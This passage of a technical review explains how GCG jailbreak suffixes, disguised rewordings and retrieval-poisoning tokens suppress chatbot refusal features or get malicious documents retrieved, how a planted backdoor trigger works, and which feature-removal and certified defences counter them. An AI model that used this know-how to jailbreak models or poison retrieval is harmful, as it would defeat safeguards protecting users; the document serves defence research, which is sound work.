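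To measure the suffix's influence there, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. In each layer, the attention heads add a vector Y to the last template token. This vector is a sum of contributions from all the tokens the heads read. If the suffix's tokens contribute Yₛ, their dominance is

D = (Yₛ · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, if Y is (10, 0), the suffix contributes (9, 2) and the request contributes (1, −2), then the suffix's dominance is 0.9 and the request's is 0.1.

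GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times as high as other text in the same position, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, almost everything that the attention heads wrote to the last template token, where the model starts its answer, came from the suffix. The model may fail to refuse because that position receives so little information about the request. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest.

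The template tokens are therefore a bottleneck, even though the attack uses nearly all of the suffix. This matches the prediction from superposition that an attack can look spread out at one stage of a network and concentrated at a later one.

### Weakening the strongest attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned this finding into a defence that doesn't require knowing whether a prompt has a suffix. It takes every contribution that an attention head makes from one token of the user's message to one of the last template tokens, ranks these by attention weight, and scales the top 1% down to a tenth of their size.

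Even 1% of contributions can be hundreds. A model with 26 layers and eight heads per layer has 41,600 contributions for a 40-token message and five template tokens, so the defence would weaken 416 of them.

The defence was tested on 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes for each of three models. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

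| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The starting success rate is 60% on every model because the researchers chose a set of prompts of which 60% had worked before, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline. It therefore does not measure how vulnerable each model is. The defence greatly reduces the success rate and lowers ordinary performance much less than SmoothLLM does, although the two defences were evaluated on different tests.

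The experiment has no control that weakens other contributions. Weakening a random 1% would be too easy a comparison, since most attention weights are small and the top 1% may account for much of the total. A fairer control would remove the same amount of attention from elsewhere. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the defence's effect comes from picking the right contributions and how much from disturbing a fragile attack.

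Ben-Tov and colleagues also created all the test prompts without taking the defence into account. An attacker who knew about it could look for a suffix that spreads its influence over many weaker contributions, but they didn't test whether such a suffix exists. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a later defence that learns which 20% of a model's attention heads to rescale, and tests it with attacks optimised against the defended model. The defended model rejected 85.2% of these attacks on average, but 20% of the heads is not a small subset.

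### Finding attack tokens in a document

Some attackers plant a document with hidden instructions instead of putting text in the user's prompt. This can work because many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer. The search system turns the question and each document into lists of numbers called embeddings, then retrieves the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The hidden instructions affect the chatbot only if the system retrieves the attacker's document. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that add a few optimised tokens to get the document retrieved.

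Researchers tested masking, which replaces tokens with a neutral placeholder, on a collection of financial questions and documents. The attacker had added ten tokens to each malicious document. When the researchers masked ten tokens at random, the document still appeared in the top five results every time, but it appeared there noticeably less often when they masked the ten the attacker had added.

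Here the chosen tokens clearly matter more than random ones, mainly because the attacker put the whole perturbation in those ten tokens. Masking them is like covering an adversarial patch on a picture. Random masks rarely hit enough of them to stop the attack, which can still work without several of them, since five optimised tokens were often enough to get a document retrieved. The attack is therefore much less fragile than a typical GCG suffix.

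A real defender would have to find the tokens first. Chang and colleagues explain that this is hard because the tokens can work almost anywhere in a document and many are ordinary words. In the financial collection, the most common token was "business". A filter for strange words would miss it, and deleting every such word would also damage legitimate documents.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes finding attack tokens by masking one short segment of a document at a time and measuring how much the document's similarity to the question falls. The defence, RAGMask, discards any segment whose masking lowers the similarity by more than a set threshold. This could find attack tokens that sit together. If the attacker has scattered them, each mask may remove only one or two, and the others may keep the similarity high. A legitimate document can also lose much of its similarity when RAGMask masks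 the sentence that answers the question.

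## Can a jailbreak be undone by editing a few internal features?

Safety training teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Many jailbreaks seem to work by weakening the features that normally lead to refusal, and deleting more features can't repair that. As in the panda example, the defender would have to restore the weakened features, but would have no plainly worded version of the request to copy their values from.

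Deleting features that look harmful can even make a model less safe. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), an expert used an inspection tool to study a jailbreak that had lowered a model's safety score to 0.66. When the expert disabled neurons that seemed to promote harmful answers, the score dropped further, to 0.5. Some of those neurons apparently helped to activate others that keep the model safe.

### A small set of refusal features

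Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the SAE features that make Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) refuse. For each harmful prompt, they selected 20 features from across the model's layers and confirmed that intervening on these features affected refusal. They then repeated the search for seven kinds of harm and found seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama that appeared for every kind. These shared features influenced refusal more than the others did.

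The remaining features seem to respond to the harmful content itself, such as violence or drugs, and to activate the shared refusal features. Suppressing these harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The refusal features are most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt, which is where GCG suffixes have most of their effect.

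Yeo and colleagues tested how a jailbreak affects these features using harmful requests reworded to look harmless. They had another language model rewrite each request in openly harmful terms, and kept the pairs in which the chatbot refused the openly harmful version. The table shows how much less active the features were on the disguised version than on the open one.

| Model | Features | Jailbreak succeeded | Jailbreak failed |
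|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 | Harm | 49% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 | Refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 | Harm | 10% | 5% |

In both models, the refusal features lost about four times as much activity when the jailbreak succeeded as when it failed. In Llama, the harm features hardly changed, so the model still represented the harmful content but the refusal features responded to it less. Similarly, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* had reported in 2024 that jailbreaks weakened the response of the weight changes that safety training makes.

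These are correlations, however. Rewording a request changes many features at once, and Yeo and colleagues didn't restore the refusal features on the disguised prompts to see whether the model would refuse again.

### Features that other features hold down

On any given prompt, about 99% of a model's dictionary features are inactive, and most inspection methods ignore them. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, point out that a feature can be inactive for two reasons. The prompt may contain nothing that activates it, or the prompt may activate it while other features hold it down. They measured the second effect with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but describe the computation a layer performs instead of the activations at one point. The suppression of feature f is

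γ = Σ |wₛ| · aₛ

where the sum runs over the active features that have a negative connection to f, aₛ is how active each one is, and wₛ is the strength of its connection. For example, a prompt might push a refusal feature up by 10, while two features related to storytelling have activities of 4 and 6 and connections of −0.5 and −1. The suppression is 2 + 6 = 8, which leaves the refusal feature with only 2. If it needs 3 to become active, it looks just like a feature that has nothing to do with the prompt.

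Swain and Dutta used PAIR to reword refused requests, for instance as fiction or technical documentation, until the model complied. They tracked ten features that affect refusal in each of three chatbots. Of the 30 features, 20 became less active on the jailbreak, and suppression increased for 19 of those 20. In the most extreme case, suppression of a feature in Qwen3-1.7B quadrupled and its activity fell from 59.6 to 11.9.

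They also strengthened the suppressing features directly, without changing the prompt. Multiplying these features' activity by eight lowered the refusal feature's activity by 42% on average and turned 29% of refusals into harmful answers, compared with only 5% when they did the same to random active features in the same layers. This is better evidence than the comparison of prompts, because the prompt stayed the same.

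A jailbreak doesn't always suppress the features that matter most for refusal. In Gemma 3 (4B), zeroing one feature ended 82.5% of the refusals in which it was active, the highest figure for any feature in that model. Under the jailbreak, that feature became 16% more active. A defender who chose which features to restore by their importance to refusal would have picked one that the jailbreak hadn't suppressed.

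### Why restoring one feature rarely works

Swain and Dutta also tried restoring features, using ten features in Gemma 2 (2B). Zeroing one of these features ended 49–85% of the refusals in which it was active. But when they set one feature in a jailbroken prompt back to its value on the original request, the model refused again in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8%).

This would make sense if refusal needs many features at once. Suppose ten features each add 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses if the total is at least 9.5. Zeroing any one feature lowers the total to 9 and the model complies, so refusal in this example is fragile in the same way that some attacks are. A jailbreak that reduces each feature's contribution to 0.6 lowers the total to 6. Restoring one feature raises it to only 6.4, and the defender has to restore nine to reach the threshold.

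The experiment is a weak test of restoration, though. It used the base version of Gemma 2, which isn't trained to follow instructions, and only three of the ten features were clearly less active on the jailbroken prompts than on the original requests. Restoring those three brought back refusal in 10%, 20% and 25% of cases. The highest rate, 30%, came from a feature that had been far more active on the jailbreak than on the original request, so restoring it presumably meant reducing its activity. Some of the 27 recoveries may therefore have come from disturbing the jailbreak rather than from repairing the damage it did. Swain and Dutta restored only one feature at a time and leave sets of features to future work.

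A defender may not need to restore every neuron that an attack suppresses. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) studied a different attack, in which someone retrains a model on harmful examples. A defence applied during that training brought back refusals, although only 63–77% of the suppressed neurons became more active again.

### Backup features

Refusal also has some redundancy. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of SAE features that refusal depends on in the chat versions of Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.1 (8B). Many of the features they found (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma) were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Yet when the researchers left these features out of the ablation, the model refused many prompts again.

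Prakash and colleagues explain this as a backup system, like the backup attention heads described earlier. Ablating the active features causes dormant ones to activate and replace them. In Llama, 74% of the dormant features they examined became active after they ablated the active ones. Ablating an equal number of random active features had almost no effect, ending refusal on no prompts in Llama and on five in Gemma.

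The Llama result is complicated by the fact that about 97% of the features that switched on did so at the token that marks the start of the text. Yeo and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, excluded this token from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative. In Gemma, the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens.

Zeroing one feature could end most refusals in Swain and Dutta's experiments, which seems to conflict with the idea that refusal has backups. The two studies used different kinds of features and different criteria for a harmful answer, which may partly explain the conflict. Swain and Dutta's results also suggest that only some features have backups. The feature with the largest effect, 85%, dealt specifically with requests for confidential information, while the one with the smallest, 49%, covered nearly every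 kind of harm. Other features can do some of what a broad feature does, but may not be able to replace a specialised one.

### Copying values from a safer model

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) took three language models and trained two versions of each, one to follow instructions and one that also had safety training. They ranked neurons by how much their activity differed between the two versions. Then, at every step of an answer, they copied the values of the top 20,000 neurons from the safer version into the other.

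These 20,000 neurons make up 2.9–5.7% of the total, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues report that copying them recovered over 90% of the safer version's performance. It closed 81–102% of the gap between the two versions' safety scores on the same benchmark and 74–80% on another, JailBreakLLMs. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons from each layer had no effect.

But this transfers the effect of safety training into a model that never had it, rather than undoing a jailbreak. The copied values come from a second, safer model running on the same prompt, so if a jailbreak also works on that model, the values will reflect that. A defender who has the safer model could also simply use it instead.

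Chen and colleagues found that many of these neurons also contribute to helpful answers, but with different activity. Setting the shared neurons to the values that favour either helpfulness or safety made the other worse. This may be one reason strengthening refusal tends to have side effects.

### Turning up one refusal feature

A defender who can't restore the right value can instead raise a refusal feature far above its normal level. In the ten-feature example, the jailbreak lowered the total to 6. Raising one feature from 0.6 to 4.1 would bring the total back to 9.5, so the model would refuse. But a harmless request might also have a total of 6, and the same change would make the model refuse that too.

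In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small chatbot from Microsoft. They listed the SAE features that were active during one typical refusal, amplified them one at a time, and chose the feature that increased refusals most consistently. They then fixed its value at 10 or 12 on every prompt. For comparison, they tried instructing the model to consider safety before answering.

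| | Unchanged | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Success of jailbreaks over several turns | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

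Editing one feature out of 24,576 made the model refuse most harmful requests. But setting it to 10 raised refusals by 35 points on harmless requests and only 32 on harmful ones, so the feature hardly helped the model tell them apart. The written instruction worked better than the edit against jailbreaks that take several turns, and it barely affected the model's knowledge or mathematics.

The model never refused a test question, so refusals don't explain the lower test scores. The feature must therefore affect computations unrelated to safety, at least when it is so far above its usual level.

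The effect depends on choosing the right feature. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering Qwen3-4B with a selected feature produced refusal rates of 95% and 93% on two sets of unsafe prompts. Steering with a random feature reduced refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, so an arbitrary edit can remove the protection the model already had.

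### Passing everything through an SAE

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tried a defence that replaces one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, as in the earlier test on CLIP, without selecting any refusal features. The reconstruction discards whatever the SAE's active features don't capture, which might include part of the attack.

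GCG suffixes were made for ordinary Gemma 2 (9B), where 77.3% of them worked, and then tried on the model with an SAE at layer 20. An SAE that allows fewer active features discards more of the layer's activations.

| Active features, on average | Suffixes that still worked |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the SAE's layer. With sparsity held fixed, it was 0.9% at layer 5, 3.7% at layer 10, 13.9% at layer 20, 8.1% at layer 30 and 51.4% at layer 35. In Qwen2.5 (7B), it was 0% at layer 7 but 59.6% at layer 23, about the same as without an SAE. By the late layers, the suffix may already have changed the features that determine the answer, in which case the SAE reconstructs those changes too.

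Across six models, suffixes made for the ordinary model succeeded 59.4% of the time without the SAE and 17.5% with it. Suffixes optimised with the SAE in place succeeded 23.2% of the time. The gap between the two kinds of suffix was much larger for Gemma 2 (9B), where those made for the ordinary model succeeded 9.2% of the time with the SAE and those optimised with it in place succeeded 38.1% of the time.

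These results look much better than those for CLIP, where the attacks almost always still worked. This may be because GCG suffixes can fail after almost any disturbance. Saiyed and colleagues don't compare the SAE with random noise of the same size, so we can't tell whether its features matter or whether any equally large error would stop the attacks.

It is also unclear how much the SAE harms the model, because Saiyed and colleagues did not test it on ordinary tasks. When there was no attack, the models answered 30.9% of harmful requests without the SAE and 16.0% with it, although in Llama 3.1 (8B) the rate rose from 18.8% to 26.1%. A model may give fewer harmful answers because it refuses more or because it has become worse at answering anything, and an SAE with only 11 active features discards a lot of information.

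Saiyed and colleagues argue that different suffixes rely on the same small set of SAE features. They listed the most active features for each text and measured the overlap between two texts as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.36 between two suffixes and 0.09 between a suffix and random text. But two random texts had an overlap of 0.33, almost as high as two suffixes. The suffixes differ from random text in a consistent way, but they don't seem to share unusually many features with each other.

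### Why a planted trigger may be easier to remove

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model by planting examples in its training data. The behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless backdoor in Gaperon, a family of language models trained mainly on English and French. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German.

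They trained SAEs on the 8-billion-parameter version and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. They then ablated up to ten of these features at layer 15. The share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French fell from 82% to 3%, and the share for German from 92% to 0%. Ablating only the best single feature produced most of the effect, with drops of 67 points for French and 90 for German. They measured these drops against a run with the SAE in place and nothing ablated, so reconstruction errors don't explain them.

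As with the probe for truth, features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour. SAEs trained on the outputs of that layer's attention heads and of its neurons also had features that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but ablating them reduced the language switch by at most four points. The effective features came from the running list of numbers the model keeps for each token, which combines the output of all the layers so far.

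A trigger is more concentrated than a jailbreak, probably because the phrase and its effect are always the same, so training can build one strong association between them. Earlier work on the French trigger found that its signal passes through a single position, the last token of the phrase, and then uses the model's existing ability to write French. By contrast, an attacker searches for a GCG suffix after training, and the search can use any combination of features that works.

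A jailbreak may also be harder than a trigger to undo with a few edits, because it weakens refusal features that the model needs, and several of them may have to recover together. A trigger adds a signal that an otherwise normal model doesn't need, so deleting the signal repairs the model's behaviour.

The choice of SAE may make the effect look more concentrated in a few features than it is. The best results came from SAEs whose training text contained the triggers in about 1% of examples, which strongly favors learning a feature for them. When only 0.02% of examples contained triggers, the largest drop at layer 15 was 38 points for French and 5 for German, although ablation at layer 26 still produced a 62-point drop for German. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't add it to the training text or use triggered prompts to choose which features to ablate.

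## When can removing features come with a guarantee?

Most of the defences so far depend on choosing the right features to remove, and an experiment can only show that the choice worked against the attacks tested. If the attacker can alter only a few pixels or tokens, the defender can avoid this choice by trying enough different removals that some will remove every altered feature. The defender then has to tell the results of those removals from the rest, and some methods of doing this come with a proof.

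A defence is certified if it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change its output. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

### Hiding most of the picture at random

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) develop a defence of this kind against attacks that change a few pixels. It keeps k of a picture's d pixels, chosen at random, and blanks the rest. A classifier trained on such pictures labels what is left. The defence repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label.

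Suppose the attacker has altered r pixels. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels from d, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid every altered pixel. The chance that a random choice misses them all is therefore

P = C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

When none of the kept features were changed by the attacker, the classifier receives the same input as it would from the clean picture, so its vote is the same. If this happens for a fraction P of the votes, the attacker can influence only the other 1 − P.

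For example, a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If the defence keeps 45 of them and the attacker has altered eight, then

P = 739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.62

The attacker can influence at most 1 − P of the votes, or about 38%. In the worst case, all of those votes move from the top label to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 2(1 − P), or about 76 points. The top label is safe if its lead is larger than that, whichever eight pixels the attacker picks and whatever values they take.

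There are too many possible choices of pixels to run the classifier on all of them, so Levine and Feizi estimated the vote from 10,000 random choices. Their guarantees therefore hold with 95% confidence. In the table, the median guarantee is the largest number of altered pixels that at least half of the test pictures provably withstand.

| Pictures | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
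| Handwritten digits | 5 of 784 | 32.3% | None |
| Handwritten digits | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| Handwritten digits | 100 of 784 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

Ordinary versions of the networks scored 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet, so the guarantee costs about 15 points of accuracy on both.

Keeping fewer pixels makes it easier to avoid the altered ones but harder to recognise the picture. With 45 pixels kept, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee protection against more than 11 altered pixels, because at 12 the chance of avoiding them all drops below one half. With five kept, the limit rises to 101, but the classifier gets only a third of the digits right.

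A guarantee is a lower limit on how many pixels an attack must change, and real attacks may need to change more. One attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the version that keeps 45 pixels, compared with nine for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, though, the guarantee of 16 pixels is well below the roughly 50 that are often enough to fool an ordinary classifier.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) divides the features into fixed groups and gives each group to a separate model, and the models vote on the prediction. Each feature belongs to only one group, so altering it can change only one vote. Altering r features therefore can't overturn a lead of more than 2r votes. In one comparison, at accuracies of 66–68%, the median guarantee covered three altered features with this method and one with randomised ablation.

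A verification program can also prove that an ordinary network resists changes to a few pixels, without removing any features. It checks that the label stays the same whatever values a chosen set of pixels takes. An image of a handwritten digit has about 80 million sets of three pixels, so a program called CoVerD checks larger sets that together contain every small one, and splits any larger set that fails. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) made CoVerD about three times faster on average.

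### Covering a patch

An adversarial patch can alter a thousand pixels, far more than randomised ablation can handle. But those pixels are next to one another, so a single mask can cover them all.

*PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small region of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. The defence looks for corrupted features and masks them before the network combines the rest. However, features that depend on such small regions are worse for recognising objects. PatchGuard's best ImageNet version classified about 55% of clean pictures correctly, while good undefended networks scored 80–90%.

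*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids this loss by masking the picture itself, so it works with any classifier. It places the masks so that any patch up to a given size fits entirely inside at least one mask. For a patch of 32 × 32 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture, it uses 36 overlapping masks of 64 × 64 pixels.

A simple vote among the 36 masked pictures would be unsafe, because most of them still show the patch. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks instead:

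1. Cover the picture with each mask in turn and record the label. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Leave it in place and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If all of these labels match the one that the first mask gave, return that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

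To certify a clean test picture, the defender tries all 36 single masks and all 630 pairs. If the classifier is right every time, no patch of the stated size can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label for that picture.

The proof relies on the fact that at least one mask, M, covers the patch wherever the attacker puts it. With M in place, the attacked picture is identical to the clean picture with M in place. The classifier was right on that picture, both with M alone and with any second mask added. None of the three steps can therefore return a wrong label:

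- In step 1, M gives the right label, so the 36 labels can't all agree on a wrong one.
- In step 2, a mask that gave a wrong label can't pass, because M is one of the second masks and gives the right label, which breaks the agreement.
- Step 3 could return a wrong label only if the most common label were wrong. But then M would be one of the masks that differ from it, and every pair containing M gives the right label, so step 2 would already have returned that label.

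The defence never has to work out which mask is M.

This table shows ImageNet results for the best version of each defence. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the defence provably classifies correctly, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is.

| Patch size (share of picture) | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, certified | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
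| 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

The same vision transformer without a defence scored 84.8%, so PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by about one point. Its certified accuracy falls as the patch grows, to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the picture and 20.5% for one covering a quarter. It is also slow, at about 0.67 seconds per picture. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy against a 2% patch to 44.3%.

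### Why the picture has to survive the masks

PatchCleanser's guarantee depends on the classifier recognising a clean picture with any two masks on it. Enough evidence for the right label must therefore remain after the defence has removed a good part of it.

Traffic signs often fail this test, because one mask can hide the small central symbol that distinguishes a sign from others. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7–4.8% of signs with normally trained classifiers. They then trained a classifier on signs covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, with extra weight on masks over the centre. This raised a ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% without changing the defence or its proof.

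They also attacked the signs with real patches. PatchCleanser with the normally trained ResNet-50 still classified 74.6% of the attacked signs correctly, compared with 85.7% after the new training. A picture without a certificate may therefore still be hard to attack in practice.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Progress since PatchCleanser has been modest. The 2025 paper *PatchDEMUX*, which extends double masking to images with several labels, still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with one label.

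*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figure, with 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. It quotes 82.4% and 64.9% for an earlier defence, MSGreedyCutout. But CertMask's proof has a gap. The defence uses one round of masks, placed so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if none does.

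The theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but they don't prove that an attacker can't manipulate the count. Suppose the model gives the right label, "dog", under each of the six masks that cover the patch. An attacker might design the patch so that the model also labels one other masked picture "dog" and all the rest "cat". "Dog" would then appear seven times, and CertMask would return "cat". Such a patch may be hard to make, but a certificate has to rule it out. CertMask's 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

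*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee, that the system will either give the right label or raise an alarm. Against a patch covering 2% of the picture, its method certified 70.1% and 73.6% of ImageNet pictures with two networks, compared with 64.9% and 57.8% for the best earlier detectors. But an attacker can set off any such detector's alarm on purpose and stop the system from giving an answer.

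*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) presents a method for certifying that the right label stays among a model's top few predictions. The method certified 29.9–57.3% of images even against patches 96 pixels wide, which cover 18% of a standard ImageNet image.

### Certifying a picture that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is measured on clean test pictures with known labels, but a system in use receives pictures that may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that the two-mask test can't certify such a picture if the patch has fooled the classifier. Masking the patch restores the right label, but the unmasked picture gets a wrong one, so the labels don't all agree. PatchCleanser may still return the right answer, but the user can't tell that it is guaranteed.

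MRCert relies on the fact that the clean picture differs from the attacked one by only one patch. If no single patch could change the defence's answer on the picture it received, the answer must be the same as for the clean picture. To prove that no patch could change the answer, MRCert has to allow for two patches, the one that may already be there and a second one, so it tests combinations of up to four masks.

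Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide. Among the pictures where the patch fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%. *PatchCURE* (2023), a faster relative of PatchCleanser, certified none. However, the extra masks make clean pictures harder to certify. Against 32-pixel patches, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean pictures and PatchCURE certified 53.4%. Both classified about 81% of clean pictures correctly.

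### Erasing tokens from a prompt

A similar idea works for jailbreaks that add tokens to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence called erase-and-check. It uses a safety filter, which is a separate model that classifies text as harmful or safe. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the defence rejects the prompt.

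If the attacker has added a suffix of at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so any request that the filter flags as harmful without the suffix stays blocked. Certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with no suffix. This was 92% when the filter was the chatbot Llama 2 and 100% on 120 test requests when it was DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task.

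The proof is simpler than PatchCleanser's because the defence doesn't need to identify the original version. It only has to stop harmful prompts from passing as safe, so one flagged version is enough to label the prompt harmful.

Attackers can also insert a block of tokens in the middle of a request or scatter tokens through it. Erase-and-check can cover these cases by erasing every possible block or every possible combination of tokens. For a 40-token prompt, the number of versions to check is:

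| Most tokens erased | Suffix | One block anywhere | Scattered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 80 | 821 |
| 6 | 7 | 226 | 4.6 million |
| 20 | 21 | 611 | 619 billion |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, checking a prompt for scattered adversarial tokens took 0.32 seconds when erasing up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. The guarantee is therefore practical for suffixes and single blocks but not for more than a few scattered tokens.

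Every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If a filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, 21 checks would reject 2% of harmless prompts and 611 checks would reject 46%. Real errors on overlapping versions tend to occur together, so the increase is smaller. With the suffix method, Llama 2 passed at least 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT at least 98%. With the block method, Llama 2's accuracy had fallen noticeably at 12 erased tokens, while DistilBERT, which had trained on fragments of harmless prompts, still passed 98.3% of harmless prompts at 30.

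ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts for these tests, and they may have been unusually easy. Erase-and-check reduced accuracy far more in Lin and colleagues' tests on ordinary instructions.

Kumar and colleagues also tried choosing which tokens to erase. GreedyEC repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most increases DistilBERT's harmfulness score. Adding twelve optimised tokens got every harmful request past the filter, but nine rounds of deletion raised detection to over 94%. This took less than 0.06 seconds per prompt. GreedyEC doesn't depend on where the attacker put the tokens, but it has no guarantee, because the search may never reach the original request.

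### Jailbreaks with nothing to erase

Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only attacks that add tokens to a request the filter would recognise. Many jailbreaks rewrite the request as fiction or spread it over several messages, so deleting any one string does not leave the plain request. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested several defences on six language models with 100 fluent jailbreaks of this kind. Erasing more tokens did not change how often the jailbreaks succeeded.

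Randomised ablation can in principle defend against an attacker who replaces tokens anywhere in a prompt. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide random tokens from a chatbot and take a vote on whether it should refuse. They report that this reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

However, their certificates are unreliable because they require a lead of more than 1 − 2P, when the correct threshold is 2 − 2P. With P at 0.62, the lead should have to exceed 76 points, but 1 − 2P is negative, so any lead passes. Their formula would certify a vote of 51% to 49% even though the attacker could influence 38% of the votes.

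### What the attacker's limit has to be

All these guarantees assume a limit on what the attacker can alter, which the defender has to set in advance. If a patch is larger than PatchCleanser allows for, there may be no mask that covers it completely, and the proof no longer applies. Overestimating the size is safer but lowers certified accuracy.

The share of pictures that can be certified also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the picture, but only 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area. It certified 63.2% against one 2% square and 45.8% against two 1% squares, which cover the same total area.

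Dense perturbations exceed the limit. If an attacker changes all 784 pixels of a digit by a tiny amount, any 45 pixels chosen will all be altered, so P is zero and the attacker can influence every vote. A 64 × 64 PatchCleanser mask covers 8% of a picture and leaves the perturbation on the other 92%. Randomised smoothing can give guarantees against small dense perturbations, but it adds noise to the whole picture instead of removing features.

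The proofs require a limit on how many features any attack can alter. An attacker who can change every pixel slightly can usually affect all the channels inside the network, so knowing that a dense attack acts through a few of them would not be enough for a guarantee. PatchGuard can give a guarantee about internal features because its networks are built so that a small patch can affect only a few of them.

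## Does removal still work against an attacker who knows about it?

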